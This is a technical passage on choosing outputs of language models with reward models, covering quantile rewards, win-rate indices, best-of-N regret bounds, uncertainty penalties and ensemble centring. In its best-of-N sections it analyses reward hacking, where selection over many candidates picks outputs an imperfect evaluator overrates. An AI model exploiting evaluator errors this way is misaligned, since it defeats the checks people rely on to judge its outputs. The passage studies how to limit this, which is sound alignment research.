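Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use quantile rewards to train language models. Their definition handles ties by counting them as half a win:

quantile reward = share of reference outputs that score lower + ½ · share that score the same

To estimate it, they draw K outputs from the reference model for the same prompt, score them with the reward model and count. An output that beats 83 of 100 reference outputs and ties with two gets 0.84. Balashankar and colleagues used K = 100 and give a limit on the error. With probability 1 − δ, the estimates for all possible outputs are within

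√(log(2/δ) / (2K))

of their true values. For K = 100 and a probability of 95%, this is 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,400 reference outputs per prompt. A single estimate is usually closer than that, with a standard error of 0.05 at K = 100 for an output near the middle of the range.

Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the quantile reward unchanged. If y scores higher than z, cubing or exponentiating both scores keeps y higher, so the number of reference outputs below y stays the same. The transformation can differ between prompts, so the arbitrary constant C(x) in rewards learned from comparisons has no effect.

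If there are no ties, quantile rewards for the reference model's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, which gives different prompts a common scale. Balashankar and colleagues confirmed that raw rewards lack this common scale by scoring 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts. For most prompts, the scores were far from evenly spread, and the pattern varied between prompts.

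The common scale measures only relative standing. On a prompt where all outputs are about equally good, moving from 0.1 to 0.9 improves the answer very little, but it counts as much as the same move on a prompt where quality varies widely.

### Where the scale matters

In plain best-of-N, a quantile reward can't change which candidate wins, because it rises with the raw score. Estimating the quantiles can only affect the order by creating ties. If 100 candidates and 100 reference outputs come from the same model, there is a 25% chance that the two best candidates both beat every reference output, so both get an estimate of 1. The system should then use their raw scores to break the tie.

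Training is different because it weighs prompts against each other and pushes harder toward outputs with larger rewards. Balashankar and colleagues show that the average quantile reward of a model's outputs equals its win rate against the reference model, so training can target win rate directly. If users will later apply best-of-4 to the trained model, the top of the scale matters more. Exponentiating the quantile reward before training raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarization, compared with the best alternative. In these tests, a larger model of the same family judged the outputs.

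*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the even spread of quantile rewards to solve a computational problem. Its training formula contains the average of exp(r/η) over the reference model's outputs, where r is the reward and η controls how closely the trained model must stay to the reference. With η = 0.1 and rewards on a standard bell curve, rare high rewards dominate this average, so a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With quantile rewards, the average is always η·(exp(1/η) − 1), or about 2,200 for η = 0.1, so it doesn't have to be estimated. On LeetCode programming problems, the method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, the best alternative.

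The reward scale also matters in best-of-N if the designer averages over uncertainty. In the earlier example, one reward model scores P 2.0 and the other scores it 0.0, but both score Q 0.8. P has the higher average score, 1.0 against 0.8. If each model's scores for reference outputs follow the standard normal distribution, converting the scores to quantile rewards before averaging reverses the ranking. P gets 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, and Q wins with 0.79 from both models. Adding 2 to all of the second model's scores doesn't change its quantile rewards, because its scores for the reference outputs also rise by 2. Quantile rewards therefore remove the problem of arbitrary constants in ensembles without a special term in the training objective.

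### An index for win rate

A short calculation, not taken from any of these papers, gives the selection index for win rate when all beliefs are Gaussian. Let R be the candidate's true reward, with mean mu and standard deviation sigma. Let S be the true reward of a random reference output, with mean m and standard deviation tau. If R and S are independent, their difference R − S is also Gaussian. Its mean is mu − m, and its variance is tau² + sigma². The candidate wins when the difference is positive, so

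index = P(R > S) = Φ((mu − m) / √(tau² + sigma²))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard bell curve gives a smaller value. With m = 0 and tau = 1, the example pool gives:

| Candidate (mu, sigma) | Quantile reward of mu | Chance of beating a random reference output |
|---|---|---|
| A (2.0, 1.5) | 0.98 | 87% |
| B (1.6, 0.5) | 0.95 | 92% |
| C (1.0, 0.1) | 0.84 | 84% |

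The right-hand column is the average quantile reward over the whole belief. If A's reward turns out to be 3.5 instead of 2.0, its quantile reward rises by only 0.02, because it was already close to 1. If the reward turns out to be 0.5, the quantile reward falls by 0.29. An above-average candidate therefore loses more from a bad surprise than it gains from an equally large good one, even though the goal includes no explicit risk aversion. For a candidate with mu below m, the effect is reversed, and uncertainty raises its chance of winning toward 50%.

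The size of the penalty depends on how much reference outputs vary. With m = 0, C wins if tau is below 0.38, B wins if it is between 0.38 and 1.82, and A wins if it is above 1.82. When tau is very large, sigma hardly matters and the order is the same as for expected reward. When tau is close to zero, all reference outputs are worth about m, and the goal is then to exceed a fixed threshold. A stronger reference model also changes the choice. With tau = 1, A overtakes B once m is above 0.95.

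These numbers are based on taking the three beliefs as given. A's sigma of 1.5 is larger than the spread of the reference outputs, which couldn't happen if the designer started from the reference distribution and updated it with a score. If the three pairs are instead raw scores and error sizes, the designer has to apply shrinkage first, and the chances of winning are then 68% for A, 88% for B and 84% for C. B is the best choice either way. Using the win-rate index after shrinkage doesn't count the same uncertainty twice, because shrinkage corrects the estimates and the index then ranks the outputs for a different goal, winning comparisons.

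Win rate, unlike expected reward, is unaffected by relabelling true reward with an increasing function, because the relabelling never changes which of two outputs is better. As with quantiles, the Gaussian formula applies only on a scale where the beliefs are Gaussian. When maximizing the 10th percentile, the best rule depends on how many prompts the system answers. Win rate avoids this problem because the expected number of wins is a sum over prompts, so the best choice for each prompt is the same however many there are.

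The calculation counts a candidate as winning if it is truly better, but the best choice can change if winning means that a noisy judge prefers it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers the candidate with probability σ(R − S), where σ is the logistic function. Averaging this over the same Gaussian distributions gives 78.9% for A, 78.5% for B and 69.6% for C, so A is narrowly the best choice. The judge's randomness makes every comparison less certain, so the evaluator's uncertainty has less additional effect.

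Expected reward can also be written in terms of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one output beats another equal the difference in their rewards. Averaging the log-odds over reference outputs and over the belief therefore gives mu − m, which ranks outputs in the same order as mu. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out this connection and notes that it fails if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also argues that the only evaluations grounded in preference data alone are those that average some function of the probability of winning against a chosen set of opponents. We can't determine from the data whether that function should be the probability itself or its log-odds.

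### Best-of-N judged by expected reward

The choice between the two goals also affects whether best-of-N is a good rule. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study expected reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that true rewards and scores lie between 0 and a known maximum. ε² is the evaluator's average squared error over the reference model's outputs for the prompt. A selection rule can use only the outputs, their scores and how likely the reference model was to write each one.

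Huang and colleagues compare a rule's expected reward with that of a comparator, an imagined model that writes better answers. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its coverage. For each output, take the ratio of the comparator's probability of writing it to the reference model's probability, and average this ratio over the comparator's outputs. A comparator that draws at random from the reference model's best 1% of outputs has a coverage of 100. (Despite the name, a high coverage value means that the reference model rarely writes what the comparator writes.)

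In the worst case, no rule can keep its regret below

¼ · √(coverage · ε²)

With a coverage of 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025. For best-of-N, the regret is at most a constant times

coverage · R_max · log(R_max/ε) / N + √N · ε

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term is the cost of reward hacking. To see where it comes from, suppose the evaluator overrates one output in every N by an amount d and is right about the rest. Its average squared error is d²/N, so d = √N·ε. A pool of N candidates contains at least one of the overrated outputs about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then tends to pick it.

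The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of N does better. The theoretical limit is proportional to ε, so for ε = 0.001 the best N gives a rate of 0.01, while the limit is 0.001.

Best-of-N does much better when no output is far more likely under the comparator than under the reference model. If the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's is about as small as the average ratio, a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. This happens when answers are either right or wrong, because the best comparator can then draw at random from the reference model's correct answers, which all have the same ratio.

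To reach the limit in general, Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each candidate the weight

weight = max(0, (score − c) / η)

and returns an output at random with probability proportional to its weight. The designer sets η, and the rule calculates the cutoff c so that the average weight in the pool is 1. Suppose four candidates score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. With η = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.5, and the rule picks the first candidate 62.5% of the time, the second 37.5% and the others never. With η = 1, the probabilities are 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%.

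These weights maximize the expected score minus η times the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the choice departs from the reference model's probabilities. The rule is pessimistic because it caps how strongly it can favour any output, however high the score. It doesn't use an uncertainty number for each candidate. For a fixed η, the cap doesn't loosen as N grows, so the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. With η = ε/√coverage, the regret matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. A designer rarely knows ε or the coverage, and has to tune η by experiment.

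The experiments covered grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with one ordinary output, using 8,192 candidates per prompt and the best η:

| Language model, task and reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH, OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
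| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The pessimistic rule prevents large losses when the reward model is weak and gives up some of the gain when it is strong. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned η but fixed N at a very large value. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well. They attribute this to the tasks, all of which have right or wrong answers. They also measured win rate on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, but the results were too noisy to show a difference between the two rules.

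### Best-of-N judged by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing the goal. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. Sriraman and Block argue that when rewards come only from comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the outputs. They also object to squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output best-of-N picks.

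Sriraman and Block therefore measure regret in win rate against the reference model. They measure the evaluator's mistakes by its pair error, the share of pairs of reference outputs it misorders, with a tie on one side counting as half a mistake. Relabeling the rewards changes neither quantity.

They also replace coverage with the E_M-divergence, or shortfall(M). This is the share of the comparator's probability that a rule can't reproduce if it may make each output at most M times as likely as it is under the reference model. For a comparator that draws from the best 1% of outputs, the shortfall is 1 − M/100 up to M = 100 and zero after that.

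Their first theorem limits the regret of best-of-N to a constant times

N · pair error · L + shortfall(N/L), where L = log(1/pair error)

A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, every rule that sees only outputs and scores has a regret of at least a constant times the smallest possible value of

M · pair error + shortfall(M)

Best-of-N with the right N therefore comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible win rate. In Huang and colleagues' setting, no choice of N comes that close to the best possible expected reward.

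A large N still leads to reward hacking. Suppose an evaluator ranks outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst 0.1% at the top. Its pair error is only 0.2%. The win rate of best-of-N is 50% at N = 1 and peaks at 94% near N = 31. It then falls to 90% at N = 100 and 37% at N = 1,000, because a pool of 1,000 usually contains at least one of the overrated outputs.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to generate N candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. With N = 3,100 and M = 31, the system picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring candidates. In the example, about 3% of the top group are bad outputs, and the win rate stays near 95% however large N becomes. Their theorem limits the regret of this rule to a constant times

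shortfall(M) + M · pair error + 1/N

Only the last term contains N, and it shrinks as N grows. The designer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best η, has a win-rate regret larger than the top-group rule's by any chosen factor. The pessimistic rule uses the numerical gaps between scores, which can be wrong even when the pair error is small.

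Conversely, a small pair error does not limit the loss in expected reward. Suppose the evaluator gives a group of outputs the same top score, but a few of them are worthless. Multiplying the true rewards of the good ones by a million changes no comparison, but it makes the loss from picking a worthless one a million times larger.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Expected true reward | Win rate against the reference model |
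| Evaluator's error | Average squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance to the comparator | Average probability ratio (coverage) | Share out of reach at M times the usual probability |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the limit | Within logarithmic factors of the limit |
| Rule that keeps its guarantee at large N | Random draw, weighted by score above a cutoff | Random draw from the top 1/M |

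The two sets of theorems are compatible. They agree when answers are either right or wrong, because the win rate is then 50% plus half the gain in accuracy.

The win-rate theorems are little help in choosing N in practice. The judge model in Balashankar and colleagues' experiments agreed with people on about 77% of pairs. If the other 23% were all the judge's mistakes, the first term of the limit for best-of-N would exceed 1, the largest possible regret, at N = 3. Some of those disagreements are surely noise in human judgment, but the judge's true error rate on pairs would have to be far below 23% for the limit to be useful at N = 100.

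Sriraman and Block extend their results to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4 in AlpacaEval. This multiplies the pair-error term by L′, the largest ratio of that model's probability of writing an output to the reference model's. This ratio can be enormous for long outputs, an objection Sriraman and Block also raise to the assumption under which Huang and colleagues found best-of-N to be nearly optimal.

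### Choosing between the goals

The case for win rate is strongest when people will judge the system by comparisons and nobody can say how much better one answer is than another. Its weakness is that a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its opponent. Suppose the earlier outputs D and E still have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, but D's risk of a reward of −100 is 2% instead of 5%. Against reference outputs whose rewards follow the standard bell curve, D wins 82.5% of the time and E wins 81.6%, so the rule picks D despite its expected reward of −1.02. Unlike the 10th percentile, win rate does reflect the 2% risk, but it treats the −100 only as a lost comparison.

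Neither theory covers whether an uncertainty estimate for each candidate helps. Best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate among rules that use only outputs and scores, but an evaluator's sigma is additional information. If the evaluator's beliefs are right, choosing the highest mu in the example pool gives an 87% chance of winning, and using the win-rate index raises it to 92%.

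## Multiplicative penalties, and normalizing per prompt or globally

The win-rate index divides a candidate's lead over the average output by a number that grows with its uncertainty. A simpler rule divides the score itself:

index = r / (1 + s)

This multiplicative penalty leaves a perfectly certain score unchanged and halves a score with an error size of 1. It is appealing because it has no penalty coefficient to choose, but it depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which comparison data don't determine.

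### Why the zero point matters

Let A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1) be scores and error sizes. The table shows the discounted scores, first as they are and then after adding the same number to every score:

| Change to every score | A | B | C | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.91 | B |
| Subtract 3 | −0.40 | −0.93 | −1.82 | A |
| Add 10 | 4.80 | 7.73 | 10.00 | C |

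A reward model trained on comparisons makes the same predictions in all three rows. Much smaller shifts also change the winner. A wins if the designer subtracts more than 1, and C wins if the designer adds more than 0.65.

After subtracting 3, all the scores are negative. Dividing a negative score by more than 1 raises it toward zero, so uncertainty becomes a bonus. If two outputs both score −2, one with an error size of 1 and the other with an error size of 0, the uncertain one rises to −1 and is chosen.

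Adding 10 causes the opposite problem, which is easier to see if we write the discount as a subtraction:

r / (1 + s) = r − [r / (1 + s)]·s

The expression in square brackets plays the role of beta and equals the index itself. It is about 1 for the original scores, between 4.8 and 10 after adding 10, and negative after subtracting 3. Shifting the scores has the same effect with any discount factor d(s) that falls as s rises. Adding C to every score adds C·d(s) to every index, so a large positive C makes the rule choose the most certain candidate and a large negative C makes it choose the least certain one. Scores from a comparison-trained reward model include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, and this constant determines how cautious the rule is.

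The discount also depends on the units of reward. Doubling all the scores and error sizes makes C win, and dividing them by ten makes A win. The designer can fix this by using r / (1 + s/k), with k in units of reward, but the result still depends on where zero is on the reward scale.

### Discounts that survive a shift

Suppose a score is right with probability q, and the expected reward is some fallback value b if the score is wrong. The expected reward is then

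index = b + q·(r − b)

Plain multiplication sets b to zero, which amounts to assuming that an output with an unreliable score is worth zero on average. Shrinkage has the same form, with the average reward m as the fallback value and the shrinkage factor in place of q. The win-rate index also uses each candidate's difference from m. Adding a constant to every reward raises r and m equally, so it doesn't change r − m or the choice. Both rules still help uncertain candidates with below-average scores, but this follows from the rules' goals rather than from an arbitrary zero.

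The designer still has to estimate the centre well. For the example pool, the discount (r − b) / (1 + s) picks C if b is below −0.65, B if b is between −0.65 and 1.00, and A if b is higher. The three candidates' average score is 1.53, so centring on the pool average picks A. With a pool this small, a sample of other outputs for the same prompt would give a better estimate of m.

Multiplying by a confidence between 0 and 1 also never turns a penalty into a bonus if the score is the probability p that an answer is correct. This score has a real zero, which means that the answer is certainly wrong, and adding 10 to it would change its meaning. But multiplication may still be the wrong rule. When answers are simply right or wrong, only the average p matters, so the discount is justified only if it corrects p. Suppose an automatic checker extracts the final answer correctly with probability q,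 and its estimate p is valid only in that case. If the answer is always wrong when extraction fails, the chance of a correct answer is q·p. If it is right 30% of the time when extraction fails, the chance is q·p + 0.3·(1 − q), so multiplying p by q underestimates this chance, especially for answers that are hard to extract.

### A published discount

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the reward by an exponential factor:

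discounted reward = r · exp(−s/k)

They set k from the average uncertainty. At a strength of 30%, for example, the rule divides the reward of an output with average uncertainty by 1.3. The units of uncertainty then no longer matter, but the choice of output still depends on where the scores have their zero point. With k = 1, the discounted scores are 0.45 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.90 for C, so B wins. Subtracting 3 from every score makes A win, and adding 10 makes C win, as with r / (1 + s).

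The same problem appears in Houliston and colleagues' derivation, which applies the discount to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write an output than the model it started from, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels between the two outputs of a pair if the designer subtracts an uncertainty penalty, but the discount multiplies it by a different factor for each output, so it no longer cancels. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge this and drop the constant because it is often close to zero in practice.

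They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. An ensemble of five reward models supplied the uncertainties and scored the results. On 500 test prompts, the average reward was −0.001 for ordinary DPO, 0.021 for the best version with a subtracted penalty and 0.099 for the best version with the discount. The standard errors were about 0.011.

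This is weak evidence for the discount as a selection rule. In the training formula, the factor becomes exp(+s/k) and multiplies each output's effect on the model. Uncertain outputs therefore have a larger effect at the start of training, when the implicit rewards are zero, and a cautious method should avoid this. The ensemble was also a poor judge, agreeing with people on only about two-thirds of pairs. For a question about herbs that cure cancer, it gave 3.1 to a list of remedies that included artichokes and Aperol, and only 0.65 to a reply warning that herbs might make things worse. The uncertainties were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.25, so no reasonable penalty or discount would have reversed the order.

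The same experiment shows why the discount would be risky in best-of-N. On the 50 test prompts with the most uncertain replies, the average reward was −0.35 for the replies people preferred and −0.42 for the ones they rejected. Because these averages are negative, the discount would typically raise the scores of uncertain outputs on these prompts, where caution matters most.

### Standardizing scores and uncertainties

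Subtracting a penalty avoids the problem of the zero point, but the designer then has to put the score and the uncertainty in comparable units. A common way is to standardize both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then to combine them with a fixed weight λ:

index = (r − mean score) / D_r − λ·(s − mean uncertainty) / D_s

Here D_r is the standard deviation of the scores and D_s is the standard deviation of the uncertainties. The two means affect all candidates equally, so we can drop them. Multiplying what remains by D_r gives an index with the same order:

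r − λ·(D_r/D_s)·s

This is a lower confidence bound with

beta = λ × (spread of scores / spread of uncertainties)

If the designer calculates both spreads once from many prompts, beta is the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues do this with an independent set of responses. In their tests of different weights, λ = 1 means ranking by uncertainty alone, so the weight on the score is evidently 1 − λ. A λ of 0.8 therefore subtracts four standard deviations of score for each standard deviation of uncertainty, and a λ of 0.2 subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation.

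Global standardization depends on the prompts' constants, because a spread calculated over many prompts includes differences between prompts, which have no effect on best-of-N. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured these differences on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For the 18 reward models and AI judges tested, between 45% and 65% of the variance in scores was between prompts. This makes D_r 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the typical spread within a prompt and raises beta by the same factor. Differences in uncertainty between prompts increase D_s, which lowers beta.

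Two reward models that predict every comparison identically can therefore get different values of beta, because their constants C(x) differ. The designer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and uncertainties before calculating the global spreads.

### How a hopeless candidate can change the winner

With per-prompt standardization, the designer calculates both spreads from the candidate pool itself, so every candidate affects beta. For A, B and C with λ = 1, beta is 0.70 and B wins. Now add a hopeless candidate D (−4.0, 0.5), which is worse than B and just as uncertain:

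| Pool | Spread of scores | Spread of uncertainties | beta | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B, C and D (−4.0, 0.5) | 2.42 | 0.52 | 4.68 | C |
| A, B, C and E (0.0, 6.0) | 0.75 | 2.35 | 0.32 | A |

D's low score makes the spread of scores nearly six times as large, which raises the penalty so much that C wins. Any D with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a score below about −0.06 would have the same effect. E has a low score and an enormous uncertainty, and adding it instead of D makes the penalty so small that A wins. A, B and C have not changed, so none of the goals discussed so far justifies changing the choice among them.

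Rescaling each pool's scores and uncertainties to run from 0 to 1 has the same defect. It gives a beta of 0.71 for the original pool and 4.29 after adding D.

A single candidate affects beta less in a larger pool. If 99 candidates have the same spreads as A, B and C, adding D raises beta only from 0.70 to 1.17. But beta differs between prompts even when pools are very large, and it can be extreme if a pool's uncertainties are nearly equal. If the scores have a spread of 0.5, the uncertainties have a spread of 0.02, and λ = 1, then beta is 25, so a difference of 0.05 in uncertainty outweighs a lead of 1.2 in score. Standardization gives uncertainty the same influence in every pool, even if the differences in uncertainty are too small to mean anything.

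### When to scale per prompt

Per-prompt standardization increases the penalty when a prompt's scores are widely spread. Shrinkage and the win-rate index decrease it in that case, so maximizing expected reward or win rate doesn't justify raising beta with the spread of scores.

There is a better case for scaling the uncertainty alone. A squared prediction error might be ten times as large for every output on a long or unusual prompt. With a single global beta, the penalty would then dominate the choice on that prompt. Dividing by a typical uncertainty for the prompt prevents this:

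index = r − λ·s / (typical s for this prompt)

The division makes sense only if the larger uncertainty numbers come from the way the detector works. If the evaluator really is ten times less accurate on unusual prompts, the division discards useful information. To find out, a designer can use outputs with known rewards to check whether the scoring errors grow with the uncertainty numbers.

Dividing the scores and the uncertainties by the same positive number never changes which output a lower confidence bound selects, but it can change the selection under a rule whose parameter depends on the units of reward, such as the variance penalty (gamma/2)·sigma². Dividing mu and sigma by the spread of true rewards for each prompt makes a fixed gamma equally cautious relative to that spread on every prompt. A designer might want this if a unit of reward means different things on different prompts,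 but keeping gamma and the original units is better if it means the same thing everywhere.

In all these cases, it is better to estimate the typical value or spread from a separate sample of outputs for the prompt. Adding D to the candidate pool then does not affect the choice among A, B and C. If the sample is small, the designer can shrink the estimate toward the global value.

### Constant offsets between ensemble members

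Arbitrary constants cause another problem when the uncertainty comes from an ensemble, because each member can have its own constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median of the members' scores meaningless. The table shows the problem with two members and three new candidates, F, G and H:

| Selection index | F | G | H | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
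| Member 1 alone | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | F |
| Member 2 alone | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | H |
| Minimum of the two | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | G |
| Minimum, after adding 5 to member 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | F |
| Minimum, after subtracting 5 from member 2 | −5.0 | −3.8 | −3.4 | H |
| Minimum, after centring both members | −0.93 | 0.17 | −0.83 | G |

The minimum is supposed to favour outputs that get acceptable scores from both members, such as G. But if one member's scores are all much lower than the other's, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble selects the same output as that member would alone. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt before combining the scores fixes this, as the last row shows. The constants then don't affect the result.

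Offsets also distort the standard deviation. Suppose the members' constants have a standard deviation of 3 and are uncorrelated with the members' other disagreements. The variances then add, so the uncertainties of A, B and C rise from 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1 to 3.35, 3.04 and 3.00. Most of this uncertainty is about an offset that all three candidates share, which has no bearing on which is best. It also shrinks the differences between their uncertainties. With beta = 1, the lower confidence bound therefore picks A over B, by −1.35 to −1.44, when it would pick B without the offsets. A penalty on the variance would still pick the same candidate in this case, because the constants add 9 to every candidate's variance. In a small ensemble, though, the constants and the other disagreements are usually correlated by chance, so offsets can change the variance penalty's choice too.

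Eisenstein and colleagues reduce these offsets by adding a centring term to the training objective, which *RewardUQ* describes as a crucial but easily overlooked step. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses ensemble uncertainty to decide which comparisons to collect, includes a similar term to stop the members from drifting apart. The term applies only to training pairs, so some offset can remain on new prompts. Centring the scores at selection time removes this remaining offset.

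With only two candidates, centring each member on the pool gives both candidates the same uncertainty, because each member's two centred scores are equal and opposite. The penalty has no effect, and the candidate with the higher average score wins. This is reasonable, because comparisons determine only the difference between the two outputs' scores, and doubt about that difference can't be assigned to one output rather than the other. To give two candidates different uncertainties, the designer can centre each member on a sample of reference outputs instead. A candidate's uncertainty then measures the doubt about its lead over a typical output.

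*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds centring into a training method. They split the comparison data into parts, train one language model on each part with a version of DPO, and use the models' implicit rewards as an ensemble. From each model's implicit reward, they subtract its average over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data, and then take the minimum over the models. The combined model gives an output a high probability only if every model in the ensemble does so after the adjustment.

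### Selecting outputs across prompts

Centring never changes the order of outputs for the same prompt, but it can change which outputs a designer keeps from a collection that covers many prompts. Developers often make this kind of selection when they filter training data. Suppose a designer applies no uncertainty penalty and wants to keep two of four outputs. The outputs for one prompt score 3.0 and 2.5, and the outputs for another score 1.0 and −1.0. Using raw scores, the designer keeps both outputs for the first prompt. After centring, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25 for the first prompt and 1.0 and −1.0 for the second, so the designer keeps one output for each.

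*RAFT* (2023) trains a language model on its own highest-scoring outputs. It mainly ranks outputs for the same prompt, on the grounds that scores learned from same-prompt comparisons are meaningless across prompts. It also considers ranking across prompts, which it says would need fewer samples if the scores were comparable.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether they are. They used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores, first using raw scores and then after centring. To centre the scores, they subtracted the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Centring lowered the average for all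 six main reward models:

| Reward model | Trained on | Share replaced | Average rating of added responses | Average rating of removed responses | Change in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
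| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The loss occurred whether they kept 10% or 70% of the responses. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after centring, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response follows instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a summarization task, it lowered the measured quality for five of the six models.

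The results for the models trained on comparisons are surprising because each prompt's constant turned out to be useful, even though the training loss doesn't determine it. This is probably because one network scores all prompts. If it learns to score a clear and complete answer above a confused one on the same prompt, it will tend to give clear and complete answers higher scores on other prompts too. The scores can therefore be partly comparable across prompts.

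Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the prompt average. When they chose the fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, the best fraction was almost always zero. Shrinking the prompt averages toward the overall average helped little, because they were already precise. Centring did worse because it removed real information about quality, which shifted the selection from prompts with highly rated responses to prompts with poorly rated ones.

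The case against centring depends on the goal. These tests measure the absolute quality of the selected responses, so a selection scores higher if it favours prompts that are easy to answer well. A designer who wants training examples that are better than usual for their prompt, or that cover many kinds of prompt, has a reason to centre. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data selected each way. The two selections overlapped little, but neither of the two AI judges detected a difference between the resulting models. Neither model clearly improved on the one it started from, so the test is weak evidence about which selection is better for training.

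The dataset also matters. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variance in human ratings is between prompts, so the constants can contain information about rated quality. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, that share is about zero, but 34% to 64% of the variance in the main reward models' scores is still between prompts. These differences between prompts can't reflect differences in rated quality, and a designer might do better without them. Fixed cutoffs also transferred poorly between the two datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

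A more direct solution is to train the reward model on each prompt's average rating. When a model learns to predict ratings, its squared error on a group of responses is the sum of two parts, one for the differences between the responses and one for their average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,239 prompts: one with the correct averages, one with averages shuffled between prompts, and one without the part for the average. When selecting across prompts, the version with correct averages chose responses rated 0.11 points higher than the shuffled version did and 0.12 points higher than the version without averages did. But the version without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, which is the task in best-of-N, with an accuracy of 76.1% compared with 75.3%.

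The two tasks also need different uncertainty penalties. Within a prompt, uncertainty about the constant C(x) can't affect the order of the outputs, so the designer should remove it by centring each ensemble member's scores. Across prompts, that uncertainty affects how outputs for one prompt compare with outputs for another, so centring would leave out a real source of error. If the evaluator was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its training data don't limit this error, and the designer needs ratings or some comparisons across prompts to estimate it.

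## Ranking by probability: pairwise wins, expected rank and chance of being best

Centring an ensemble's scores removes constants that have no bearing on which output is best. A designer can also avoid these constants by asking only how the candidates are likely to be ordered. This takes a joint belief, which is a single probability distribution over the true rewards of all the candidates together. Three kinds of number follow from it:

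- The pairwise win probability is the chance that one candidate's true reward is higher than another's.
- The expected rank is a candidate's average position from the top, so a lower number is better.
- The chance of being best is the probability that a candidate has the highest true reward in the pool.

The win rate against a reference model is also a probability of winning, but there the opponent comes from outside the pool.

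### Calculating the three indices

The simplest method is to draw many times from the joint belief about the candidates' true rewards, rank the candidates in each draw, and count the results. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026), which covers combining medical trials, gives an example with three treatments and 10,000 draws. One treatment comes first in 5,000 draws, second in 4,000 and third in 1,000, so its chance of being best is 50% and its expected rank is 1.6.

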